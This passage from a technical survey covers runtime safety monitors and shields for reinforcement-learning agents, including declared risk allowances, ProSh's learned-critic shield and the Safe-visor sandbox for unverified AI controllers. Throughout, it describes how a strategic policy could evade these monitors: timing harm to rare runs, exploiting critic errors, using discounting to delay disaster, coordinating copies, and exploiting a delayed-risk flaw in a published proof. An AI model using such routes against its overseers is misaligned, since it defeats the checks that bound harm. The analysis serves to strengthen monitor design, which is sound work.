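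None of the three agents was adversarial, so these experiments mainly measure how much ordinary behaviour a monitor permits. The claim about strategic policies rests on the proofs. The greedy agent in the larger drone grid comes close to a worst case, since its risk of 0.200 under the offline monitor equals the allowance. In power management, the same agent reached only 0.097 under an allowance of 0.2. The experiment can't show how much more risk a strategic policy could have taken, but the proof limits the total to 0.2.

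The constructed monitors were fast enough for many uses. With the greedy agent and an allowance of 0.2, the offline monitor processed 1,600 to 2,300 choices per second, including the time to simulate the environment, and the online monitor processed 700 to 1,800. The zero-allowance monitor processed 2,200 to 2,900. The constructed monitors are slower partly because they solve a small linear program at each step to check whether a proposed choice is a mixture of choices already on the list. In most cases, the offline monitor nearly reached its final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data.

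Memory use stayed below 500 megabytes and depended more on the variety of histories than on the size of the model. The online monitor needed 432 megabytes for the smaller drone grid and 99 for the larger one. In power management, the offline monitor needed 391 megabytes, while the memoryless monitor, which drops the histories, needed 27. Long episodes were the main computational burden. When Heck and colleagues lengthened the episodes in the smaller drone grid from 10 steps to 200, the online monitor slowed from 2,200 choices per second to 300.

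## Making the policy declare how it will spend the allowance

A constructed monitor reserves the allowance for certain histories before the run starts, and the policy can't change that division. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead has the policy divide the allowance itself. Before each chance event, the policy must declare how much of the remaining allowance to assign to each possible next state, and the monitor checks that these amounts are consistent. The monitor therefore doesn't need to infer what the policy would have done in branches that the run never reached.

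### What the policy declares

The monitor stores a remaining allowance q, which starts at ν. At each step, the policy submits a choice d, meaning a probability for each action, and an allowance α(s′) for every possible next state s′. The monitor accepts the submission if

$$\sum_a d(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{ for every } s'$$

The declared allowances may not exceed q on average, and none may fall below β. The operator computes β beforehand as an upper bound on V_min, and β equals 1 in unsafe states. When the run reaches a state s′, α(s′) becomes the new remaining allowance.

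In the two-branch game, the policy has no action to choose before the coin toss, but it must still declare an allowance for each side. The two allowances can total at most 1, because each side has probability 0.5 and the overall allowance is 0.5. The policy may declare (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), for example, but not (1, 1). An allowance of 1 permits the risky action on that side, an allowance of 0 rules it out, and an allowance of 0.5 permits it with probability 0.5. The saturated monitors for this game also split the allowance into p and 1 − p, but their designer chooses p once for all runs, whereas here the policy chooses it in each run.

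The drone's interesting declaration comes at take-off, before the first flight's weather is known. The table shows the smallest allowances four policies would need, given a total of 0.1 for the day.

| Policy | Calm start | Gusty start | Average | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route in calm air only | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.024 | yes |
| Short route all day if the day starts calm | 0.077 | 0.025 | 0.067 | yes |
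| Short route all day if the day starts gusty | 0.006 | 0.348 | 0.074 | yes |
| Short route always | 0.077 | 0.348 | 0.131 | no |

The floor stops a policy from declaring an allowance below the lowest risk it can achieve. Without it, the drone could declare an allowance of 0 for a gusty start, where even the most careful flying carries a risk of about 0.025, and claim the rest for a calm start. If the day then began with gusts, every available choice would exceed the remaining allowance, and the monitor would have to break its own rule. A policy can use this method to leave a monitor that applies thresholds with no choice it can permit.

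To rule this out completely, β must never be lower than V_min. The usual calculation starts from 0 and approaches V_min from below, so it gives a value that is too low if it stops early. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses interval iteration, which approaches V_min from both sides. Every state must also have an action whose average β over its next states is at most the current state's β. The monitor can then always replace a bad submission with that action and declare β for each next state.

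Declared allowances also handle risks that a policy takes repeatedly. Suppose the earlier agent, which can stop safely or work with a 1% chance of disaster, has an allowance of 0.1. Working uses 0.01 of the allowance for the disaster, and the rest goes to the case where the agent survives, so the remaining allowance falls to 0.091 after one round and 0.005 after ten. The agent may then work an eleventh time with probability at most 0.48. *RECREG* (2026) uses a simpler scheme that gives each time step its own risk budget, with the budgets adding up to at most the total allowance. This also gives a sound bound, but splitting the allowance evenly over 100 steps would again rule out working at all, and a budget tied to a time step can't depend on the weather.

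### Why the risk stays within the allowance

The soundness proof treats the remaining allowance as a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, never exceeds its current value. The remaining allowance after t steps is written q_t, and it stays at 1 after a disaster.

1. The monitor accepts a submission only if the declared allowances average at most q_t. So the expected value of q_{t+1}, given everything so far, is at most q_t.
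2. Applying this repeatedly from the start gives an expected q_n of at most ν, for any number of steps n.
3. The remaining allowance is never negative, and it equals 1 if a disaster has happened by step n. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of a disaster by then:

$$\Pr(\text{disaster by step } n)\le\mathbb{E}[q_n]\le q_0=\nu$$

4. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is also at most ν.

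The same argument applies from any point in a run. If the remaining allowance in some state is 0.3, the probability of disaster from there on is at most 0.3, whatever the policy tries to do. A declared allowance is therefore a binding upper limit. A policy can't hide a planned disaster by declaring a small allowance for the branch where it would happen, and it gains nothing from misreporting, because a declaration that is too low only restricts its later choices.

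The seven coin flips that defeated the optimistic shield don't help here either. The policy can move its allowance of 0.01 towards one of the 128 sequences, doubling it with each favourable flip until disaster is permitted. But this takes the same amount away from the other sequences, so the overall probability of disaster stays at 0.01.

The paper states its safety theorem only for memoryless policies in the enlarged model, whose states consist of the original state and the remaining allowance. Such a policy may use q but nothing else about the past. A strategic policy might also remember its earlier coin flips or the order in which events happened. The proof above covers this case because step 1 doesn't depend on how the policy chose its submission. The monitor checks the same inequality after every history, and the expectation can be conditioned on everything the policy remembers. *Robust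 Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states its soundness theorem for policies that use the whole history.

A policy can exploit advance knowledge of a chance event, but not its memory of the past. Step 1 uses the model's probability for each next state, which must be correct given everything the policy knows. Suppose the drone has a weather forecast that the monitor's model doesn't include. Before a gusty day it declares 0.348 for gusts and 0.038 for calm air, which averages 0.1. Before a calm day it declares 0.077 for calm air and 0.19 for gusts, which the monitor also accepts. The drone can then take the short route on every flight, and its risk is 0.131. Because the policy knows which weather is coming, it can declare a lower risk for the other weather without giving anything up. For the same reason, the monitor must receive the declaration before the chance event and must keep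 the record of q itself.

As with the two running-total shields, a trusted component has to draw the action from the stated probabilities. An operator without such a component can instead require the inequality to hold for each action separately. The proof then holds however the policy picks its action, but the policy can no longer offset a risky action with a high probability of choosing a safe one.

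### Why good policies survive

Any policy whose risk is within the allowance can declare, after each history, its actual probability of ending in disaster. At every step, the possible next probabilities average out to the current one, and none is below V_min. So if β equals V_min, the monitor accepts every submission and leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged. The best policy within the allowance therefore remains available.

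In practice β is slightly above V_min, which rules out some policies that use up nearly all of the allowance. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that the loss of reward goes to zero as β approaches V_min, if some policy's risk is strictly below the allowance. The enlarged model also has an optimal policy that needs no memory beyond q. At each step, this policy mixes at most two actions, because the monitor imposes only one limit on the mixture.

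Heck and colleagues proved this combination impossible for monitors that receive only the history and the current choice, so their theorem does not cover monitors that also receive declarations. With declarations, a policy that is risky only on the left branch of the two-branch game reaches that branch with an allowance of 1. A policy that would be risky on both branches has no valid declaration that permits this, so the monitor restricts it on at least one of them.

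The same explanation resolves the apparent conflict with *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where the policy must also declare allowances to the shield. The paper's optimality theorem requires that, for every safe policy, some policy follows the shield's rules and earns nearly the same reward. Heck and colleagues instead require the monitor to leave every safe policy unchanged, even though the policy declares nothing.

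A policy that only outputs actions must learn to declare allowances too, or someone must compute its risk in every possible next state. A policy that misjudges its future risk stays safe but may be unable to take a risky action when it matters. For example, a policy that declares (0.5, 0.5) in the two-branch game can't take the risky action on the left with certainty, even if a better declaration would have allowed it.

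### Tests on small environments

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the following tasks.

| Task | States | Longest episode | Allowance | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 100 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 250 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
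| Bridge crossing, versions 1 and 2 | 400 | 600 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man | about 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty, and a run becomes unsafe if the agent uses the fast filling rate more than 20 times. In the colour-bomb grids, the agent must reach a coloured zone without stepping on a bomb, and in the bridge grids it must get past lava. An action moves the agent in a random direction with probability 0.1 near the bombs and 0.04 near the lava. In Pac-Man, the agent collects coins, which the monitor ignores, while avoiding one ghost.

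The shielded agent respected the limit throughout training and testing in every task. It also reached the maximum reward of 1, or almost reached it, in the colour-bomb and bridge tasks. It learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in the bridge tasks. There, plain PPO quickly learned to go straight to the goal, which is the best route if the lava doesn't matter, while the shielded agent had to discover the bridge or a long way around the lava.

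The other baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, which turns safety violations into a penalty whose weight adjusts during training, and CPO, which limits each update so that the new policy should still meet the constraint. Both seemed to learn the constraint, but they earned much less reward than the shielded agent. When the experimenters relaxed the allowance to 0.5, CPO found good policies in media streaming and the simpler colour-bomb grid, though it took far longer. PPO-Lagrangian didn't converge in either of those environments, and neither method converged within a million steps in the harder colour-bomb grid or the bridge tasks.

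These results mainly show that an agent can learn useful behaviour while declaring allowances. They are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because a training run for media streaming has only about 625 episodes of 40 steps. Even a policy that used the full allowance of 0.001 would cause less than one violation per run on average. The reason to believe the limit is the proof, which assumes that the model's probabilities are correct.

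Small errors in the model can accumulate. If the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most η, the remaining allowance can rise by at most η per step on average, and the risk over n steps is at most ν + nη. An error of 0.001 per step makes this bound useless over 1,000 steps. The bound is a worst case, but a strategic policy would look for actions whose danger the model underestimates.

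*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested shields that use probabilities estimated from data. The experiments used two variants each of media streaming, a colour-bomb grid and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When the 2025 shield used simple estimates in place of the true probabilities, it often missed the required level of safety with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust version computes a range for each probability and checks declarations against the worst values in those ranges. It met the required level but earned less reward when data were scarce. In one Pac-Man variant, the ranges from small samples were too wide to build any shield. Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, so the comparison can reveal only fairly large violations. The samples came from a simulator that covered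 every state and action, so the policy being monitored could not influence them.

### A learned estimate instead of a model

Many environments are too large or too poorly understood for anyone to compute V_min. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts declared allowances to such environments by replacing the model with a learned estimate. It limits expected cost rather than the probability of disaster. Each step may have a cost, such as 1 for each step in a hazardous zone, and a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

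A neural network called a critic learns Q̂(s, a), an estimate of the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. V̂(s) is the smallest of these estimates across the actions in state s. The shorter conference version of *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) defines a shield that tracks a remaining budget x and works as follows.

1. The policy proposes a probability and a budget y for each action, where y must be at least Q̂(s, a).
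2. If these budgets average at most x, the shield accepts the proposal. Otherwise it shifts just enough probability to the action that the critic rates as safest.
3. If x is below V̂(s), the shield takes that safest action with certainty.
4. After action a leads to state s′, the new budget is

$$x'=\hat V(s')+\frac{y-\hat Q(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Any budget beyond the estimated minimum therefore carries over in the same amount to every possible next state. The policy can divide its budget between actions, but not between the outcomes of one action. A finer declaration would help little here, because the shield doesn't have the probabilities needed to check it.

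In the two-branch game, with a cost of 1 for disaster and no discounting, ProSh's shield would give each side a budget of 0.5. A policy could not declare (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the shield would block a policy that always takes the risky action on one side, even though that policy is within the limit. This is why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove only for deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome, that the shield still allows the best safe policy. For other environments, they suggest learning which next states should get more of the budget.

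The safety guarantee covers random environments too. Let Δ be the largest error in Q̂ for any state and action. If the starting budget x₀ is at least V̂ in the starting state, then

$$\text{expected discounted cost}\le x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The error term comes from the budget update, which subtracts the estimate for the action just taken and adds the estimate for the state it led to. Each estimate can be wrong by up to Δ, so the budget can be too generous by up to 2Δ per step. The discounted sum of these errors over all future steps is at most 2Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2Δ/(1 − γ).

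In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set γ to 0.995, which makes the error term 400Δ. With a cost limit of 10, an error of 0.025 somewhere in the critic doubles the guaranteed limit. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of a run cannot exceed 200, so an error of 0.5 leaves no guarantee.

The method still worked well on six simulated robot tasks, with cost limits of 10 for running, hopping and circling and 5 for reaching a goal. The agent stayed under the limit throughout training in the running and hopping tasks, and after a short initial period in both circling tasks. In the goal tasks, average cost was mostly below the limit, but some runs went over it. Four of the five baselines violated the limit more often or by more in most tasks. The fifth, PPO-Saute, was at least as safe but earned very little reward in the goal tasks. None of the agents was trying to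 raise the cost. A bound for an agent that was trying to would require the critic's largest error, which is hard to measure in a continuous environment.

### Exploiting errors in the estimate

A strategic policy can look for a single critic error that works in its favour and use it repeatedly, whereas an ordinary agent runs into errors by accident and some of them cancel out. Suppose stopping has zero cost, working has an expected cost of 0.01 per round, and the critic wrongly estimates the cost of working as zero. The shield then deducts nothing for each round, so the policy can work forever even if it starts with a budget of zero. With γ = 0.995, its expected discounted cost is 0.01/(1 − 0.995) = 2, which is within the bound of 4.

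A policy can also exploit a critic that is too pessimistic. The shield gives each new state a budget of at least V̂, the critic's estimate of the minimum risk from that state, so an overestimate gives the policy extra budget. If the critic overestimates this minimum by 0.02 but correctly rates the action that leads to the state, the policy gains 0.02 by entering it and can spend that on harm. Cautious estimates therefore don't make the shield safe unless they are consistent from one step to the next.

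A critic with high average accuracy can still have a large Δ, because Δ is its *largest* error. The critic may be nearly perfect in ordinary situations and badly wrong in very rare ones, and a strategic policy can steer towards those. Hamel-de le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero, such as certain very large neural networks, or a finite table of states and actions that the agent explores sufficiently, which a strategic policy might have a reason not to do.

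Discounting leaves a loophole even with a perfect critic. If disaster has a cost of 1 and the starting budget is 0.01, a policy can behave harmlessly for 919 steps and then cause disaster for certain. The guarantee still holds, because a cost of 1 that far ahead counts as less than 0.01. The shield's update also allows this, because it divides the unspent budget by γ at each harmless step, raising it from 0.01 to 1 over this period. In long runs, ProSh's guarantee therefore can't replace a limit on the probability of disaster unless the designer turns off discounting, which makes the error term grow without limit. The 2025 shield avoids this problem because it doesn't discount future disasters.

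The safety calculation also has to include any randomness added after the shield acts. ProSh, for example, adds noise to the agent's actions during training so that it explores. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an extra error term for cases where another policy has a small chance of taking over at each step. With γ = 0.995 and a 1% chance per step, the term is about 134 out of a possible 200. The term is calculated as if every interruption led to the worst possible outcome, which is far too pessimistic for a stable robot but not for one next to a cliff.

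### What a sound bound leaves open

With an exact model and honest sampling, the 2025 shield keeps every policy within the allowance, but a policy that aims for disaster can use all of it. Any monitor that preserves every behaviour within the allowance has this problem, because some of those behaviours have a risk of exactly ν. On the two-parcel day, a strategic drone can reach a risk of 0.1 with declared allowances, compared with 0.024 under the absolute threshold of 0.1. The threshold did better only because the day was short, but a sound monitor can still be less safe in a particular case.

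Even an agent with no harmful aim may use the whole allowance. Heck and colleagues' greedy agent did so under the offline monitor at all three allowances in the smaller drone grid. An operator should therefore choose an allowance that would be acceptable as the actual risk, rather than set a generous one and hope the agent stays well below it.

The policy can also choose when to cause harm. Suppose the allowance is 0.01, the agent could avoid all risk, and a visitor enters the building in one run out of a hundred. The policy can declare an allowance of 1 for runs with a visitor and 0 for all others. It can then make disaster certain whenever a visitor comes and still keep the overall risk at 1%. An operator can prevent this by putting a ceiling on declared allowances. If no safe state may have an allowance above 0.2, the risk from any safe state that the run reaches is at most 0.2. The ceiling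 must not fall below β, and it blocks some policies that would have been within the overall limit.

A limit on the probability of disaster also doesn't control how bad the disaster is. If the unsafe states include accidents that cost $1,000 and accidents that cost $1 million, an allowance of 0.01 permits an expected loss of $10 or $10,000, depending on which kind the policy steers toward. The operator can set a separate allowance for each kind of accident, and the soundness proof applies to each one. But the safest action for one kind may be dangerous for another, so the operator must make sure that one policy can meet all the limits at once. If someone can put a reasonable number on each kind of accident, the operator can instead measure harm as a cost, as ProSh does.

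The policy usually gets a new allowance with each episode, as it did under the monitors built from a log. If the allowance is 1%, a policy that always uses all of it has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster in 100 independent episodes. When the episodes run one after another, the policy can't raise this figure by remembering earlier ones, because the risk in each new episode is at most 1% whatever happened before. To keep the total risk over the 100 episodes to 1%, the operator would have to cut each allowance to about 0.01% or carry the remaining allowance forward from one episode to the next.

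Carrying the same allowance forward is safer but eventually stops useful work. Even the most careful drone has a risk of almost 1% per day, so a total allowance of 0.1 would cover ten days of flying, after which the drone would have to stay in the depot. Most operators will therefore want to renew the allowance at some point. Withdrawing the policy after its first disaster limits how many disasters it can cause, but doesn't make the first one less likely.

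Copies that run at the same time can raise the chance of a disaster above 63%. Suppose 100 copies of an agent each have an allowance of 1%. The first copy declares that it will use its allowance only if a random number between 1 and 100 is 1, the second only if it is 2, and so on. All the copies then see the same random number. Each copy is within its own limit, but one of them causes a disaster every time. To prevent this, the operator would need a single monitor that applies one allowance to all the copies together.

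## Sandboxing an unverified controller in a hostile environment

The monitors described so far assume that each next state is random, with known probabilities. That assumption fails when someone else's choices affect what happens, as when a drone follows a vehicle whose driver decides where to go. One remedy is to treat that person as a second player who may want to cause a disaster, and to require the risk limit to hold whatever they do.

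The Safe-visor architecture takes this approach. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021) describes the earliest version, which handles only random noise. *Safe-Visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) extends it to more complex safety rules and accounts for errors in the monitor's model. *Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) adds the second player, and *Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) applies the result to a neural network that flies a quadrotor. The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) cites the 2021 architecture and the 2023 version.

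### Three components in one loop

The *unverified controller* proposes inputs to carry out the system's task. It may be a neural network or code from an outside supplier, and it may propose different inputs in the same state at different times. The architecture requires only that its proposals be inputs the system can accept. The *safety advisor* is a policy, computed in advance, that minimizes the probability of a violation. The *supervisor* compares each proposal with a limit and executes either the proposal or the advisor's input.

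The term "sandbox" comes from computer security, where it means an environment in which untrusted software can run without reaching the rest of the machine. Control engineers already had a similar design, Simplex, in which a simple verified controller takes over from a complex one. In the original Simplex design both controllers can do the task, whereas the Safe-visor advisor only has to keep the system safe, which gives the unverified controller more freedom.

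The operator chooses a horizon of H steps and a maximum tolerable probability η of a violation within it. So η plays the same role as the risk allowance ν. (In the 2023 paper η is the minimum probability of staying *safe*, so its 0.99 corresponds to 0.01 here.)

### The second player

Player I chooses the control input, and Player II chooses the disturbance. The controller, advisor and supervisor count as one player because only one input reaches the system at each step. The next state depends on both players' choices and on random noise. In the quadrotor experiments, Player I sets the quadrotor's acceleration and Player II sets the acceleration of the ground vehicle below it.

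Both players know the full state, and Player II moves after seeing Player I's input. This order affects the risk. Suppose a drone and a vehicle each pick left or right and collide if they pick the same side. The vehicle can always cause a collision if it picks second, but if both pick at once, as in Shapley's original game, the drone can halve the risk by choosing at random. Giving Player II the last move therefore produces a limit that holds under either arrangement. The advisor also gains nothing by randomising under this order, so a lookup table is enough.

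The advisor's table comes from the same backward calculation as V_min, with a maximum over disturbances added. With n + 1 steps to go,

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\min_{u}\max_{w}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,u,w)\,V_n(s')$$

where u is the control input and w the disturbance. V equals 1 in unsafe states, and V₀ equals 0 in all others. The advisor uses the input that achieves the minimum.

This calculation needs a finite list of states, but positions and speeds are continuous. Zhong and colleagues therefore divide the safe region into a grid and let one point represent each cell. For the quadrotor, they used cells of 0.02 metres by 0.02 metres per second, which gave 2,001 states for each direction of motion, with 25 control inputs and 12 disturbances.

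Some safety rules refer to the past. In the quadrotor tests, the north–south offset from the vehicle must never exceed 0.5 metres, and once it is within 0.3 metres, it must be within 0.4 metres at the next step and 0.45 metres at the step after that. A small finite automaton tracks such a rule. Adding the automaton's state to the system's state turns a breach of the rule into an ordinary unsafe state.

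### What the supervisor checks

The supervisor can't compute the controller's true risk because, as Zhong and colleagues point out in the 2021 architecture paper, it doesn't know what the controller would have proposed in states that the run didn't reach. It uses the history instead. For a proposed input u in the current state s_k, it computes

$$C_k=\prod_{t=0}^{k-1}\min_{w}\Pr(\text{no violation at step }t+1\mid s_t,u_t,w)$$

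$$Q(s_k,u)=\max_{w}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_k,u,w)\,V(s')$$

and accepts the input if

$$C_k\,\big(1-Q(s_k,u)\big)\ge 1-\eta$$

The first factor, C_k, is the chance of having stayed safe along this history. For each past step, it uses the probability of no violation given the state the run reached and the input the system executed. The second factor is the chance of staying safe from now on if the supervisor accepts this input and the advisor takes over afterwards. Both factors assume the worst disturbance, even for past steps where the supervisor observed Player II's action.

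The supervisor therefore counts past risk conditionally on the history reached. An input with a 1% chance of immediate disaster multiplies C_k by 0.99, whether the run was certain to reach that state or had a one-in-a-million chance. The optimistic shield would multiply that 1% by the history's probability, so a policy could get a certain disaster past it by flipping seven coins first. With the supervisor, those flips leave C_k at 1, and it then rejects an input that makes disaster certain.

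The rule also needs no trusted component to sample the controller's actions, because the supervisor receives the input after any randomisation and never uses the controller's stated probabilities.

While C_k is still 1, the test is the same as the absolute threshold with θ = η. The product makes the test also account for past dangers. With η = 0.1, the agent that can stop or work gets ten rounds of work, as it did under the optimistic shield. In Heck and colleagues' three-state example, with a limit of 0.2, the test allows one risky action but not two, and unlike the pessimistic shield, it accepts the risky action in either position. On the drone's two-parcel day with η = 0.1, the test makes the same decisions as the absolute threshold of 0.1.

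In the two-branch game, η is 0.5. The coin toss can't itself cause a disaster, so C_k is 1 on either side. The risky action leaves a 0 chance of staying safe, which is below 0.5, so the supervisor blocks it on both sides. The rule is sound in this game but, like the pessimistic shield, stricter than necessary. If the risky action caused disaster with probability 0.5 instead of 1, the supervisor would accept it on both sides, and the total risk would be exactly 0.5.

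### Risks that arrive one step late

All four papers state a theorem that the supervisor keeps the probability of a violation within η. The theorem does not hold in general, because C_k counts only violations that could have happened *immediately* after each input.

Suppose η is 0.01 and a drone can perform a manoeuvre that damages a rotor with probability 0.01. If the rotor is damaged, the drone crashes one step later, whatever the advisor does. Otherwise, the drone is unchanged. The advisor can avoid all risk by never performing the manoeuvre, so the limit is achievable.

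1. The controller proposes the manoeuvre. The product is 1 and the chance of staying safe afterwards is 0.99, so the supervisor accepts.
2. If the rotor survives, the drone is back where it started. No crash could have occurred during the manoeuvre itself, so the product is still 1.
3. The controller proposes the manoeuvre again, and the supervisor accepts for the same reason.

After 100 manoeuvres, the chance that the drone has damaged a rotor is 63%. If the crash came in the same step as the damage, the product would fall to 0.99 after the first manoeuvre, and the supervisor would reject the second. Delaying the crash by one step therefore raises the worst-case risk from 1% to 63%, and to almost 100% over a long enough horizon.

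When the supervisor accepts the manoeuvre, it counts the delayed risk as future risk. If the run then turns out well, the supervisor stops counting that risk as future risk and never counts it as past risk. A strategic controller can repeatedly take such risks and recover the allowance they used.

The proof in the 2022 paper by Zhong and colleagues wrongly applies the supervisor's guarantee to every history, when it covers only inputs that the supervisor accepts. They expand the probability of staying safe step by step, replace each average with its worst case, and arrive at a product along one particular history. They then argue that the supervisor keeps this product at or above 1 − η along every history. But when the supervisor rejects an input, it executes the advisor's instead, and in a state like that of the damaged drone, the advisor's input also fails the test.

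The earliest version is much less exposed. Zhong and colleagues there shorten the horizon until the advisor can keep the risk within η from *every* safe state, which rules out damaged drones. Delayed risk can then roughly double the limit but no more. The supervisor accepts nothing once the product is below 1 − η, and from any safe state the advisor alone stays safe with probability at least 1 − η. The overall probability of a violation is therefore at most

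$$1-(1-\eta)^2=2\eta-\eta^2$$

or 1.99% for a limit of 1%. A strategic controller can get close to this bound by first using up nearly all of the limit on immediate risks, and then repeatedly gambling on ending up in a state where even the advisor's risk is η.

The later versions require only that the advisor can meet the limit from the starting states. This matters for physical systems, where most failures happen some time after the actions that cause them. A quadrotor near the edge of its permitted band, moving outward too fast to stop before crossing it, has not yet broken any rule. An adversarial controller could repeatedly approach the edge and retreat whenever the noise was favorable, and the product would include only part of the danger.

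### A conditional charge that works

A different charge removes the loophole. Instead of the immediate risk, the supervisor can charge each input for how much it worsens the best achievable chance of staying safe. It keeps a number G, which starts at 1 − V(s₀). After an input u in state s, the new value is

$$G'=G\cdot\frac{1-Q(s,u)}{1-V(s)}$$

The supervisor accepts the input only if G′ is at least 1 − η. The advisor's input has Q = V, so it leaves G unchanged and is always available. (If V(s) is 1, disaster is already unavoidable against the worst disturbance, and G can stay as it is.)

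This rule is sound. From any point in a run, whatever the controller and the disturbance do, the probability of staying safe until the horizon is at least

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,(1-V(s))}{G}$$

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left.

1. With no steps left in a safe state, the probability of staying safe is 1. V is 0 and G is at least 1 − η, so the bound is at most 1 and the claim holds.
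2. Suppose the claim holds with n steps left, and the run is in state s with n + 1 steps left. The executed input u changes G to G′. By assumption, each next state s′ has a chance of at least (1 − η)(1 − V(s′))/G′ of staying safe. The average of 1 − V(s′) is at least 1 − Q(s, u), because Q already assumes the worst disturbance. The chance from s is therefore at least (1 − η)(1 − Q(s, u))/G′, which equals (1 − η)(1 − V(s))/G.
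3. At the start, G equals 1 − V(s₀), so the bound is 1 − η.

The second step holds for any input that the supervisor executes, however the controller chose it. The controller may use the full history, randomize its choices, or have advance information about Player II's moves, and the two may cooperate. In the rotor example, the first manoeuvre lowers G from 1 to 0.99. The supervisor rejects a second manoeuvre because it would lower G to 0.98.

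This is a multiplicative form of the ledger that counts each action's full excess risk against the allowance. If the advisor can avoid all risk from every safe state, V is 0 in those states and G equals the product C_k. The published rule is then sound without changes, which is why it worked for the agent that could always stop.

Conditional charging is conservative, like that ledger, because the supervisor evaluates a rare branch as if the run had been certain to reach it. In the two-branch game, the corrected rule blocks the same actions as the published one.

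In return, the limit also holds in rare situations. G never rises, so from any state the chance of staying safe is at least (1 − η) times what the advisor alone could achieve. With declared allowances, a policy could use its whole 1% on the rare runs with a visitor in the building. The corrected rule limits the visitor's risk to 1% if the advisor could keep the visitor entirely safe.

### What the finite model costs

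These guarantees apply to the grid, but the controller acts on the continuous system. Zhong and colleagues therefore bound the difference between the two. At every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, the outputs of the real system and the finite model (such as their positions) stay within a distance ε of each other. To maintain this bound, the architecture runs the finite model alongside the real system and translates each abstract input into a real one, correcting for the difference between the two systems' states.

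Before estimating any risk, the supervisor therefore also checks whether an abstract input exists that would keep the finite model close to the real system under the proposed input. If there is none, it rejects the proposal, even if the proposal is safe. If there are several, it uses the one with the highest estimated risk.

The safe region shrinks by the distance ε because the finite model counts a position as unsafe if any real position within ε of it would be unsafe. For the quadrotor, ε was 0.0674 metres, so the finite model had to stay within about 0.43 metres of the vehicle to guarantee that the real quadrotor stayed within 0.5 metres.

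The probability δ is a charge for every step, because the calculation treats each loss of closeness as a violation. The advisor's equation becomes

$$V_{n+1}(s)=(1-\delta)\min_{u}\max_{w}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,u,w)\,V_n(s')+\delta$$

so even an advisor that never takes a risk has a calculated risk of 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ after n steps. With δ = 0.01, this is 7.7% after eight steps and 99.8% after 600. A positive δ is therefore affordable only over short horizons, and the quadrotor and motor experiments used δ = 0.

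Accepting a small δ can still be worthwhile if it allows a simpler model. Zhong and colleagues give an example with two cars, in which the follower must come within a distance of 3 of the leader within eight steps and then stay there for three steps. The full model has three variables. Dividing each into 100 cells gives a million states, and the table of transition probabilities would need about 149,000 gigabytes. A model with one variable needs 101 states and 1.55 megabytes. With this simpler model, δ was 0.01 and ε was 0.80, so the target range in the finite model had to be narrowed to distances between 0.8 and 2.2, less than half of the permitted range.

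A finer grid reduces ε but slows the supervisor's decisions. For an electric motor with two variables, going from 10 to 60 cells per variable cut ε from 0.50 to 0.076 and let the advisor guarantee a lower risk, but the supervisor's average time per decision rose from 0.24 to 0.50 milliseconds. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so this approach suits systems that have few variables or that engineers can simplify.

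A strategic controller can't exploit the abstraction error by steering towards places where the grid is inaccurate, because ε and δ bound the error at every step that the supervisor allows. A learned critic like ProSh's doesn't rule this out unless its largest error is known. But ε and δ only measure how far the grid differs from the system's equations, not how far those equations differ from the real machine. The earliest version did not account for the grid's error, so only experiments could support its guarantee for the continuous system.

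### The experiments

The table gives the main results. East–west and north–south motion had separate supervisors, so where a cell has two acceptance rates, the first is for east–west motion and the second is for north–south motion.

| System and controller | η | Horizon | Inputs accepted | Runs with a violation: controller alone | Runs with a violation: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room heating, heater always off | 1% | 40 steps (6 hours) | 19.1% | 100% | 0.98% |
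| Traffic light, alternating red and green | 0.05% | 8,186 steps (13.6 hours) | 8.5% | 100% | 0.042% |
| Electric motor, trained network | 0.1% | 21,000 steps (7 minutes) | 84.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Simulated quadrotor, random inputs | 1% | 600 steps (1 minute) | 70.5%; 70.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Simulated quadrotor, trained network | 1% | 600 steps (1 minute) | 92.8%; 92.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Real quadrotor, trained network | 1% | 600 steps (1 minute) | 2.5%; 8.0% | 100% | 0 |

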